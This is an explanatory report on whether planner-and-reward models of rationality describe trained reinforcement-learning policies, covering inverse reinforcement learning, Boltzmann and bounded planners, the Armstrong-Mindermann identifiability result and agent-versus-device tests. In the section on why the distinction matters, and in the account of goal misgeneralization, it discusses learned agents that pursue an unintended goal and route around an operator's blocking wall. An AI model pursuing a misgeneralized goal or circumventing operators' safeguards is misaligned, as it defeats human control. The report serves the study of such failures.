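# Whether planner-based models of rationality fit trained neural network policies

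## What it means to describe a policy as a planner

A planner-based model of rationality explains a system's behaviour as the product of a reward function, which gives numerical scores to states of the world or to actions, and a planner, which turns those scores into a way of acting, well or badly. Researchers use such models to infer what people value from what they do (inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL). People also assume this kind of model when they say an AI system "is pursuing" some outcome. Many AI agents, however, are neural networks that training has adjusted until they score well. Nobody wrote a planner into them, and whether training produced one is an empirical question whose answer varies between networks.

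### Policies, rewards and planners

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to the field, defines a state as a complete description of the world at one moment and an observation as a description that may leave things out. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. In deep reinforcement learning, this rule is a neural network whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. For a game with a fixed set of buttons, the network receives an observation and outputs a probability for each button, and the agent picks a button at random according to those probabilities.

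After each action, the environment supplies a reward, which is a single number. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor below 1 so that they count for less. The value of a state is the expected return from that state if the agent follows its policy. OpenAI notes that people in the field often use "policy" and "agent" interchangeably, as in "The policy is trying to maximize reward." This is harmless as shorthand, but it assumes that the network is trying to do something.

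In this report, a planner is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, a definition from Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). The planner captures how sensibly the agent acts, including its mistakes. A planner and a reward function that together reproduce an observed policy form a planner-reward pair. A perfect planner returns the policy with the highest expected return. A bounded planner works within stated limits, such as a maximum number of moves to look ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention forgetfulness and false beliefs among the human limits that a realistic planner would have to reproduce. Another common choice, the Boltzmann-rational planner, picks better actions more often than worse ones but doesn't always pick the best.

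A planner in this sense is a mathematical description written by an observer, and the definition does not require the system itself to compute it. Some systems do run a planning procedure, and for them the planner description is true by design. OpenAI's *Part 2*, which surveys kinds of training algorithm, explains that these systems need a model of the environment, meaning a function that predicts the next state and the reward. With a model, an agent can simulate several courses of action and choose between them. In one simple version, model-predictive control, the agent computes the best plan over a fixed window of time, carries out the first action, discards the rest and plans again. The game-playing system AlphaZero also plans, using a tree search that improves on the moves its network proposes.

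### How training changes a network

The harder cases come from model-free training, which supplies no model of the environment. Policy-gradient methods are a large family of model-free methods, including PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which was used to train many of the game agents in this literature. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* describes the basic idea, which is to make actions more probable if they led to a high return and less probable if they led to a low one.

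Many of these methods train two outputs side by side. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the value of the current situation, and training uses the estimate as a baseline. In *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), each action changes the actor's weights in proportion to

(*g* − *v*) · ∇ log π(*a* | *h*)

Here *g* is the return that followed the action *a*, *v* is the critic's estimate given the observations *h* so far, and the last term is the direction to shift the weights to make *a* more probable. If the critic's estimate was 0.4 and the episode's return was 1, the difference is +0.6, and the update makes the action more likely in that situation. With a return of 0, the difference would be −0.4, and the update would make the action less likely. The critic is used only during training, and the finished agent chooses its moves using the actor's probabilities.

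This procedure never gives the network a search routine or a copy of the reward function to consult. Reward enters as a multiplier on changes to the weights. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues from this that a trained network need not come to aim at reward, because reward strengthens certain actions in certain situations. He adds that a process which selects for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. The essay reports no experiment, and Turner allows that some networks might end up aiming at reward. The point about selection needs little support, though. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate it with an imaginary agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red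 things would do equally well in these mazes, but not in mazes with blue doors.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that training could still produce a network that itself runs a planning algorithm, because planning works well on the task. For example, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found internal plans in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, although its training was model-free. Knowing how a network was trained therefore doesn't settle whether it plans.

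### Three policies on a two-row grid

The policies in this example are hypothetical. An agent can move up, down, left or right on a grid with two rows and ten columns, and a move into a wall or over the edge leaves it where it is. In every training episode, the agent starts in column 4 of the top row, and a coin lies at the right end of the same row, in column 10. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A discount factor slightly below 1 gives shorter routes a higher return.

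Training might produce any of these:

- The *coin planner* compares possible routes and takes a shortest one to the coin.
- The *right-end planner* compares possible routes and takes a shortest one to the last square of the top row, whatever lies there.
- The *rightward heuristic* moves right on every turn and compares nothing. It is a heuristic policy: it maps the situation to an action without weighing outcomes.

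During training, all of these policies make the same six moves and earn the same return, so the reward does not favor any of them. Which one emerges depends on what the network learns most easily. Telling them apart requires changing the grid.

| Layout | Coin planner | Right-end planner | Rightward heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training layout | Six moves right, reaches the coin | Six moves right, reaches the coin | Six moves right, reaches the coin |
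| Coin moved to column 1 | Three moves left, reaches the coin | Six moves right, misses the coin | Six moves right, misses the coin |
| Wall in column 7 of the top row | Eight-move detour, reaches the coin | Eight-move detour, reaches the coin | Stops in column 6 |
| Both changes | Three moves left, reaches the coin | Eight-move detour, misses the coin | Stops in column 6 |

Moving the coin behind the agent distinguishes the coin planner, which turns round, from the other policies, which carry on to the right. Separating the right-end planner from the heuristic requires the wall. The right-end planner drops into the lower row, passes the wall and comes back up, while the heuristic advances two squares and then pushes against the wall until the episode ends.

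Experiments on real agents have the same structure. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports that trained agents in a platform game called CoinRun ran past the coin to the end of the level after researchers moved it. In the grid example, this corresponds to the second row of the table, where a planner with the wrong goal and a policy with no planner behave identically.

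### The descriptive, predictive and mechanistic claims

Someone who watches the agent in training and reports that "it is planning to reach the right end" could mean any of three things.

The weakest reading, the descriptive claim, is that a planner model summarises the behaviour already observed. This is true of the rightward heuristic in training, since its six moves are exactly those of a right-end planner. The claim is also very easy to satisfy. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioral objective" for whatever a system's behaviour appears to optimise, and they concede that even a brick arguably has one. An observer can always write down a reward function that assigns 1 when the system does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise, but such a function is useless even though it fits perfectly.

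The predictive claim is that the same planner and reward function also predict what the agent will do in new situations. This claim can fail even when the descriptive claim holds, as it does for the rightward heuristic. A model that treats the heuristic as a planner aiming for the right end fits all of its training behaviour but wrongly predicts that it will detour around the wall.

That failure does not rule out every planner. A right-end planner that looks only six moves ahead can solve the training layout, but with the wall in place it starts eight moves from its goal, so none of its plans reaches the goal and its first moves are arbitrary. A planner that falsely believes the lower row is closed would find no route at all, and if it broke ties by moving right, it would press against the wall exactly as the heuristic does. An observer can therefore make the planner description fit the behavior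 afterwards by adding a suitable limit or error. Because the observer chose that addition to match what the agent had just done, the repaired model has not yet predicted anything, and it needs a further test on a layout not used to make the repair.

An agent may do well in training because it has memorised its levels, in which case its failure on new ones has little to do with its goals. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built the Procgen suite to address this problem. In its 16 arcade-style games, which include CoinRun, a program generates the levels and varies the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. Experimenters can therefore train an agent on a limited set of levels and test it on others. All the games use the same set of 15 actions and show the agent colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, so one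 training setup works for all of them.

Cobbe and colleagues found that agents overfitted strongly to small sets of training levels, and that closing the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar levels could take as many as 10,000 training levels. Agents trained on a single fixed sequence of levels became competent at the early ones but learned almost nothing that carried over to levels in random order. So good play on unfamiliar Procgen levels is strong evidence against a memorised route. But those levels come from the same generator as the training levels, so they don't test anything the generator holds constant. If it always puts the coin at the right end, ten thousand levels distinguish a planner that seeks the coin from one that seeks the right end no better than one level does. The informative tests are off-distribution, meaning they use situations of a kind that never occurred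 in training.

Even a planner model that passes such tests may be wrong about how the policy works internally. Suppose we extend the rightward heuristic into a *sidestep rule* that moves right if the square to the right is free and otherwise changes rows, except that at the right end of the top row it keeps pressing right. With the wall in column 7, this rule goes right twice, down once, right four times and up once, which is eight moves, the fewest possible. It also takes the fewest possible moves for every other arrangement of walls on this grid that leaves a route open. To pass from one column to the next, the agent needs a row in which both squares are free. There are only two rows, so if the current row is blocked, any open route must use the other one, and the rule changes rows only when it has to. A right-end planner model therefore predicts where the sidestep rule will end up, and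 in how many moves, on every passable layout of the grid. Yet the rule looks only one square ahead and doesn't compare possible futures. A larger maze with dead ends would reveal this difference, because a free square to the right can lead to a dead end there.

The sidestep rule does not satisfy the mechanistic claim, which is that the system internally represents possible futures, compares them and acts on the result. Hubinger and colleagues insist that behaviour alone cannot establish such a claim, because it concerns the algorithm the system runs. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so. Bush and colleagues offer three testable conditions. The agent must form plans and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does. Earlier work had shown that Sokoban agents of the type they studied play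 better with extra computing time, which looks like planning. Bush and colleagues did not accept this as proof, because complex learned heuristics might have the same effect. They went on to look for plans in the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and to alter them.

Proving that an agent plans internally would still not identify its goal. An observer might know that the agent on the grid plans, but think it is trying to reach the coin when it is actually trying to reach the right end. That observer will wrongly expect the agent to turn left when the coin moves to column 1.

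### Why the difference matters

Suppose that reaching the right end does some harm, and an operator blocks the top row to prevent it. The wall permanently stops the rightward heuristic. A right-end planner goes around it, and around any later wall, as long as its search can find a route. The precaution therefore works against only one of the two policies, although they were indistinguishable both in training and when the coin moved.

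Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue something other than the trained objective. They think this could be worse than incompetence, because a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable one can only cause accidents. Their argument depends on the agent being competent, which does not require it to be a planner. They acknowledge that their experiments do not demonstrate an optimisation process inside the network. The sidestep rule has no such process, yet it would get past the operator's wall. But it has no way round an obstacle that its few clauses do not cover, whereas a planner can find a detour that its training did not include and its operator did not anticipate.

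## Writing down planner models, and why one of them always fits

To judge whether a planner fits a policy, an observer needs a formula that predicts actions from a candidate reward function. The common formulas differ mainly in the mistakes they allow, so an agent's mistakes are the best evidence for choosing between them.

### Optimal and Boltzmann-rational planners

The simplest formulas start from the value of an action. Suppose an agent in state *s* takes action *a* and acts perfectly ever after. Its expected return is

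*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[ *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ · max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) ]

Here *s′* is the next state, E averages over possible next states, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in *s′*. The optimal planner picks an action with the highest *Q* and gives every worse action a probability of zero. If the agent takes a worse action even once, the observer must reject either the planner or the reward function.

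The Boltzmann-rational planner tolerates slips. It chooses action *a* with probability

*P*(*a* | *s*) = exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a′*))

where the sum covers all the available actions and β is the rationality parameter. With two actions worth 10 and 8 and β = 1, the better action has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. Halving β to 0.5 lowers this to 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Only the gap between the values matters, so actions worth 110 and 108 give the same probabilities. Slips become rarer as the gap grows: at β = 1 and a gap of 5, the agent picks the worse action less than 1% of the time. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β means nothing until someone fixes the scale of the rewards.

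*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) lists another standard formula, maximal causal entropy. Under this model, the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus at every step for randomness in its choice of action. Because the bonus also covers later steps, the agent may favour an action that leaves many options open over the action with the highest *Q*.

The Boltzmann formula uses the exact value of every action and adds error only when the agent chooses, independently at each step. An example is the two-row grid with its wall in column 7, where the agent receives a reward of −1 per move until it reaches the right end, with β = 1 and no discounting. From column 6 of the top row, the shortest route takes six moves and starts with a step down. The formula gives that step a probability of 0.53 and a push against the wall a probability of 0.20. Ten pushes in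 a row have a probability below one in ten million, but an agent following the rightward heuristic pushes until the episode ends. Armstrong and Mindermann make the general point that repeated mistakes distort any inference that assumes this kind of noise.

### Planners that search, commit and replan

In large problems nobody can compute exact values for every state. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, therefore model an agent that searches for a while, commits to a partial plan and searches again when the plan runs out. Their model has these steps:

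- *Goal.* The agent draws a goal *g* from a fixed list, such as one of three gems.
- *Plan.* If the current plan still covers the present state, the agent keeps it. Otherwise it draws a search budget, which is a maximum number of states to examine, and extends the plan as far as the budget allows.
- *Action.* The agent carries out the next action in the plan.
- *State.* The environment moves to a new state, and the cycle returns to the plan step.

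The budget varies at random. At the settings that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used to generate their test agents, it averages 38 states. The search itself is a noisy version of A-star, a standard route-finding method that ranks each state *s* by an estimated total cost

*f*(*s*, *g*) = *c*(*s*) + *h*(*s*, *g*)

where *c* is the cost of getting to *s* and *h* is a quick guess at the remaining distance to the goal. Ordinary A-star always examines the state with the lowest *f* next. The noisy version picks a state with probability proportional to exp(−*f*/*k*), so a larger *k* makes the search more erratic.

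Such an agent fails when a trap lies farther ahead than it searches. In the puzzle Doors, Keys & Gems, an agent walks through a maze to collect a gem, and each key opens one door and then disappears. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that uses its key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem, when it should have fetched two more keys first. It gets stuck at the second door. The agent's distance estimate ignores doors, and its search stops too early to correct the estimate.

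A committed planner also persists with a bad plan. Alanqary and colleagues compare someone who takes one step out of the house before turning back for their keys, which looks like a slip, with someone who walks all the way to the bus stop first, which looks like a plan that left out the keys. Boltzmann noise can produce the long walk only as a string of separate slips, but a committed planner can produce it from a single bad search.

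To infer a goal, the observer runs the model many times with different goals and budgets, keeps the runs that match the agent's moves so far, and extends them as the agent makes more moves. In a pilot study by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, eight people watched ten trajectories through the maze and judged which gem the agent wanted. The model's inferences correlated with people's judgments at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann baseline.

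Alanqary and colleagues repeated the comparison with more people and a richer model, in which the agent can also execute an unplanned action or briefly confuse its goal with a similar one (for example, stacking lettered blocks to spell "paer" instead of "pear"). Their model correlated with average human judgements at 0.87 in the maze, with 18 participants, and at 0.86 in the block-stacking task, with 27. In both tasks it fitted better overall than any other model they tried, including the Boltzmann model. The trapped agent shows why the Boltzmann model fitted less well. People recognised the agent's goal as soon as it opened the first door, although they could see that it would never reach the red gem, while the Boltzmann model shifted towards the yellow gem because it was the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

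On trajectories that contained only slips, the Boltzmann model fitted human judgements slightly better than the bounded planner did. It also did well on bad plans in the block task, where the agent could undo most of them in one or two actions. In the maze, however, it could fit long mistakes only by making the agent nearly random, because it treats all errors as independent slips. Its best-fitting β there was only 0.125. An agent with that β, choosing between a step towards the gem and a step away from it, steps towards the gem just 56% of the time.

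These correlations show that people watching a fallible agent think of it roughly as a bounded planner, but not whether any particular agent is one. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues scored the models on naming the agent's true goal, the comparison was closer. Halfway through the maze trajectories, their bounded-planner method ranked the right gem first in 74% of cases, compared with 60% for a Boltzmann baseline. Three quarters of the way through, the baseline led by 80% to 74%. But the baseline had an unrealistic advantage, because it used the full trajectories, supplied beforehand, to choose which states to evaluate. Without them, its value calculation never converged and it scored 33%, no better than guessing among three gems. So part of the bounded planner's benefit is that an observer can feasibly compute it.

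### Errors that suggest a heuristic policy

A heuristic policy doesn't compare outcomes, so its errors should depend on what a situation looks like, not on how bad a mistake would be.

| Model | Typical error | What makes the error rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal planner | None | Nothing to reduce |
| Boltzmann-rational planner | Isolated slips | A larger gap in value between the actions |
| Planner that searches and replans | Walks into traps beyond its search, or finishes a bad partial plan | A larger search budget or a better distance estimate |
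| Heuristic policy | Follows an unfamiliar or misleading feature | Situations that look like those in training |

Suppose two junctions look alike, but a wrong turn adds two moves in one maze and twenty in the other. A Boltzmann-rational agent should take the wrong turn much less often in the second maze, while a policy that reacts only to how the junction looks should take it equally often in both. Repainting the walls leaves the value of every action unchanged, so a Boltzmann-rational agent should make mistakes as often as before, but a policy that recognises walls by their colour may start bumping into them.

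The contrast is weaker for planners with small budgets, because they rely on the distance estimate *h*, which is a heuristic. If the budget covers only the next step, the agent moves to whichever neighbouring square has the best estimate. The bounded planner is then a heuristic policy, so its mistakes will also occur where features are misleading.

### A planner for every reward function

Patterns of error are informative only if the observer limits which planners are allowed. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without such a limit, for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. A planner is any function from reward functions to policies, so *p* can be the function that returns π for every reward function, including *R*.

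Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any goal. Armstrong and Mindermann go on to construct three planner-reward pairs that reproduce a given policy and explain nothing about it. For a policy that presses right in every state, they are:

- *An indifferent planner with zero reward.* The reward is 0 for every action. The planner returns "always press right" for any reward function at all.
- *A greedy planner with a reward for pressing right.* Pressing right earns 1 in every state and any other button earns 0. The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, which is always right.
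- *An anti-greedy planner with a penalty for pressing right.* Pressing right earns −1 and any other button earns 0. The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, which is again right.

An agent that wants nothing, one that wants to press right, and one that wants to avoid pressing right but always fails would all take the same actions.

The sign reversal works for any pair. Define the negative of a planner by (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), so the reversed pair gives exactly the same policy. The right-end planner from the grid has a counterpart whose reward penalizes the right end and which always chooses the worst route by that reward. The two agree on every layout, so moving coins and walls cannot distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with a milder ambiguity that IRL researchers already knew about, in which several reward functions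 make the same behaviour optimal. Watching an optimal agent in enough different environments can resolve that ambiguity, except for harmless changes such as multiplying all the rewards by two.

Requiring a plausible planner does not prevent a perfect fit either. Skalse and Abate note that any policy which gives every action some probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward function. Suppose a noisy version of the rightward heuristic presses right 97% of the time and each of the other three buttons 1% of the time. With β = 1, we can fit this policy by making the "goal" to press right, so that pressing right earns 0 and any other button earns −4.57. Since the agent can always press right from then on and earn 0, these rewards are also the *Q*-values, and the Boltzmann formula returns probabilities of 0.97 and 0.01.

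The theorem assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state, so there is nothing left to predict. An observer who has seen only the training layout can still test a planner model on new layouts, although the indifferent planner makes no prediction about the wall until someone specifies what the policy does there. The theorem shows that an observer can't infer an agent's goal from a fit to its behaviour without some assumption about the planner.

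### Why simplicity does not remove the degenerate pairs

A natural response is to choose the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the object in question. By this measure the indifferent planner looks expensive, since it has to contain the whole policy. But every other compatible pair contains the policy too, in the sense that running the planner on the reward function produces it. This gives a recipe:

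1. Take the shortest program that outputs a compatible pair (*p*, *R*).
2. Add an instruction to run *p* on *R*, which yields π.
3. Add an instruction to build a planner that ignores its input and returns π, and pair it with a reward of zero.

The new program outputs the indifferent pair and is longer than the shortest program only by the added instructions. Similar additions produce the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, and a few minus signs turn any pair into its opposite.

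The argument depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c*-reasonable if operations like these add at most *c* to the length of a program. A language would not qualify if it used the single symbol 0 for the agent's true planner and reward function but needed an enormous program for every other pair. Such a language looks contrived, but researchers have not agreed on what makes a language reasonable.

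Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the indifferent pair, because that pair takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But an observer could meet this requirement by dividing the states into two groups and using the indifferent pair in one and the greedy pair in the other, so that the complexity is split about equally between the planner and the reward function.

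Still, the proof only places the degenerate pairs within *c* of the minimum. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves a pair's probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. If the true pair were the shortest, simplicity could favour it by a wide margin. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not happen for people, because a sensible account of someone's preferences contains much more information than their behaviour does. It has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number sways the price a person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Judgements about what counts as irrational also differ between cultures, and even for one person on different days. They offer this as a conjecture with supporting reasons, and it applies poorly to a small game agent. If a network does run a short search for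 the right end of a level, "search for the right end" may be the shortest description of its policy, although the sign-reversed twin would be only a few bits longer.

### Choosing the planner in advance

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These beliefs cannot come from observation alone. Most IRL methods make such an assumption by fixing the planner and solving for the reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) frames the practical question as how much error an observer must remove from the assumed planner before the inferred reward function becomes accurate.

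Skalse and Abate first answered this for a modest standard of accuracy, under which the inferred reward function need only have the same optimal policies as the true one. A method that assumes an optimal planner fails this standard if that assumption is wrong in any way. The Boltzmann model meets it whenever the agent gives every action some probability and gives the best actions the most, so the observer need not know the exact form of the noise. Under a stricter standard, where the inferred reward function must rank all policies correctly, the only error the Boltzmann model tolerates is a wrong β. None of the usual models meets either standard if the observer has the wrong discount factor or is wrong about how actions change the environment.

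A slightly wrong planner model might be harmless in practice, so *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how far off the inferred reward function can be. On its scale from 0 to 1, a distance of 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically. The paper proves that any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward function at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one, which makes the two nearly unrelated.

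The reason is a change to the reward function called potential shaping, which gives each state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*) and adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*. If γ is the agent's discount factor, these additions cancel over a whole episode, apart from a constant that depends on the starting state, so they don't affect which policies are better. But if the observer assumes 0.99 and the agent's discount factor is 0.98, a remainder of 0.01 × Φ(*s′*) is left at every step. Φ can be any size, and if it is 1,000 in some state, the remainder there is 10, which could outweigh the original rewards. An observer who assumes 0.99 cannot tell the original and shaped reward functions apart, even though they rank policies differently for the agent.

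Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. If two actions are worth 0.01 and 0, a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 picks the first 50.25% of the time. Reversing the reward function lowers this to 49.75%. The two reward functions are at the maximum distance of 1, but the policies differ by half a percentage point. An observer who estimates probabilities from a limited number of moves could easily infer the wrong reward function.

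These results rule out a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, but many particular inferences may still be sound. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the candidate reward functions can help. For instance, if only one transition earns a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used short lists of goals, which may explain why their method still worked when its assumptions were wrong. Three quarters of the way through each maze trajectory, it ranked the correct gem as the most likely goal in 58% of cases for agents with Boltzmann noise and 79% for human players, compared with 33% for guessing.

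A short list of candidates can also mislead, because it may leave out the right answer. Suppose an observer of the grid considers only two goals, the coin and the right end, and assumes Boltzmann noise with β = 1 and a cost of 1 per move. The coin is in column 1, and the agent moves right six times. Each move is e², or about 7.4, times more probable if the goal is the right end, so after six moves the odds favour that goal by about 163,000 to 1. The agent could still be the rightward heuristic, which has neither goal. The odds only compare the listed candidates and don't measure whether any planner describes the agent well.

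### What access to a trained network adds

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inferring the preferences of people, whose brains an observer cannot open and copy. But a researcher with a trained network has its weights, often knows the reward used in training, and can alter the network and observe how its behavior changes.

With the weights, a researcher can run the network on any input. *Learning human preferences*, a post about levels of access to an agent, calls a complete map from inputs to outputs black-box knowledge. The theorem already assumes this knowledge, so no number of extra test levels can overcome it. White-box access also covers the internal mechanism. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls a bet from Bob. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confident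 manner that he holds better cards. She calls in both cases, but a program for the first Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is high, while a program for the second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is low. Reading the program settles which Alice is playing, provided that a variable called "chance of winning" really represents that chance. A network's activations have no labels, so researchers have to work out what they represent.

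Interventions help because a planner assigns a policy to every possible reward function, but behaviour reveals its output for only one. Suppose a researcher finds a group of activations that seems to store the agent's destination and changes it from the right end to column 1. If the agent turns round and navigates around walls to get there, the researcher has seen the planner's output for a second reward function. An indifferent planner would have kept going right. The greedy pair can still explain the result, but only if that one change rewrote the reward for every state at once, in exactly the pattern that a route to column 1 requires. The intervention does not rule out the sign-reversed twin, because the predictions stay the same if the stored quantity is treated as a destination to avoid and the rest of the network as perfectly self-defeating.

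Knowing the training reward also makes some goals less likely. Training favoured actions that led to reward, so a goal that would have scored badly in training is unlikely unless the agent also acted against that goal. This makes the sign-reversed twin implausible, because it needs two errors that cancel exactly. Knowing the reward does not help us choose between the coin and the right end as the goal, because training rewarded both equally. The experimenter also knows the discount factor used in training, but the network need not weigh future reward in the same way, and a heuristic policy does not weigh it at all.

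How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on the purpose of the attribution. The post *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes attributing preferences to something so as to predict it from working out its preferences so as to satisfy them. Armstrong and Mindermann had the second aim, for which a reversed sign would be a disaster. An operator who wants to know whether an agent will get past a wall can treat the sign as a convention, because the twins take the same route. But the operator does need to know whether there is a planner at all, which the formalism handles awkwardly because it represents every policy as a planner-reward pair. Its closest description of a policy with no goal is the indifferent planner with zero reward. That pair is an absurd description of a person, but it is the most accurate of the three for the rightward heuristic.

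## Comparing a planner description with a non-planner one

To allow that a policy may have no planner, an observer needs to compare planner-based descriptions with ones that contain no reward function, using the same score for how well each predicts the system's behavior.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes this kind of comparison between "device" and "agent" descriptions of a system. A device description maps inputs to outputs, such as "if the room is colder than the set temperature, start heating". An agent description names something that the system optimises, such as "keep the room close to the set temperature". For a thermostat, the two are about equally simple. For a falling stone, the agent description "it wants to reach the ground" is worse because it doesn't explain the stone's parabolic path, which Newton's laws predict directly.

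To compare the two, the observer lists candidate devices and candidate goals. Each candidate has a prior weight, which is its probability before any evidence, and each implies some probability for the moves the system actually made. Averaging these probabilities over the devices, according to their weights, gives *P*(moves | device). The same average over the goals gives *P*(moves | agent). If agents and devices are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

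*P*(agent | moves) = *P*(moves | agent) / [*P*(moves | agent) + *P*(moves | device)]

An observer can derive move probabilities from a goal only by also assuming a planner. Orseau and colleagues use an ε-greedy planner, which takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Unlike a Boltzmann-rational planner, it is as likely to make a serious mistake as a minor one. They average over all values of ε between 0 and 1, so the observer doesn't have to choose one.

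The test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which are the candidate goals. A device chooses its move based only on the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. That still allows more than 100 trillion different devices.

Suppose a system that is already moving right makes ten more moves right through empty cells, directly towards one of the balloons. Under their formulas, the planner for that balloon gives these moves a probability of 1/11, averaged over ε. The balloon's prior weight is 1/4, so the agent side gives the moves a probability of at least 1/44. The device side gives them 1/286, because it spreads its weight over many possible reactions to an empty cell. The odds are therefore at least 6.5 to 1 in favour of an agent, although "keep moving right" would explain the path equally well. If the observer had listed forty goals and only one fitted the path,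 the agent side would give the moves a probability of 1/440, and the odds would favour a device.

Orseau and colleagues scored several paths they made the system follow. Each score in this table is a negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a description gives to the observed moves. Lower scores are better, and a difference of *d* between two scores corresponds to odds of e^*d* to 1.

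| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning whenever a wall is in front | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The direct route to the magenta balloon favours an agent over a simple device by about 940 to 1. The clumsy route to the blue balloon favours an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1, because that balloon is hard to reach and a simple device would be unlikely to get there at all. A short reactive rule predicts the wall-turning path much better than any of the four goals does, though an observer might be tempted to write "it wants to avoid walls".

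On the random path, the device description scores only slightly better than the other description, and both do worse than uniform guessing. A model that gave each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6. A "device" result can therefore mean very little.

Whether the observer calls a system an agent or a device also depends on which planners the observer allows. On a path that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, devices scored 64.5 and agents with a fixed goal scored 92.1 (lower is better), so an observer with only the fixed-goal planner would have called the system a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent score improved to 30.3, better than the device score.

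Calling a system an agent is a claim about predicting its behavior, and it leaves open what mechanism produces that behavior. Orseau and colleagues make this point with the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing system. The network plays at a high level even without AlphaGo's tree search, by mapping each position directly to moves. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of weights, so "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description, even though the network only reacts to positions.

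### The formal definition of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues build this comparison into their formal definition of goal misgeneralization. A policy meets the definition if, in the new environment, its reward is low and its trajectories are on average more probable under the agent description than under the device description. The observer can then apply Bayes' rule again, to the candidate reward functions, to infer which one the policy appears to pursue.

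The definition therefore requires a planner, because nobody can calculate the agent side without one. Langosco and colleagues mention two options. One is a noisy planner that makes a trajectory exponentially more probable as its reward rises. The other, which they call intractable, is to train a new agent on each candidate reward function and record what it does. They use the ε-greedy planner in their own calculation. A policy could meet the definition under one of these planners but not another.

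They tested the definition in a 20-by-20 gridworld where every accessible square is a candidate goal. A device's input is again the kind of cell in front of it. The trajectories came from scripts that imitate different ways of generalizing:

| Scripted behaviour | Agent score | Device score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, shortest path to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 3.6 million to 1 for an agent |
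| Goal moved, shortest path to its old place (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 8 million to 1 for an agent |
| Start moved, random moves (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 14 to 1 for a device |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 485 million to 1 for an agent |

The odds are calculated assuming natural logarithms, because Langosco and colleagues do not state the base. For the capability failure, the rounded scores give 20 to 1, but the paper's reported 6.74% probability of an agent gives a more exact 14 to 1.

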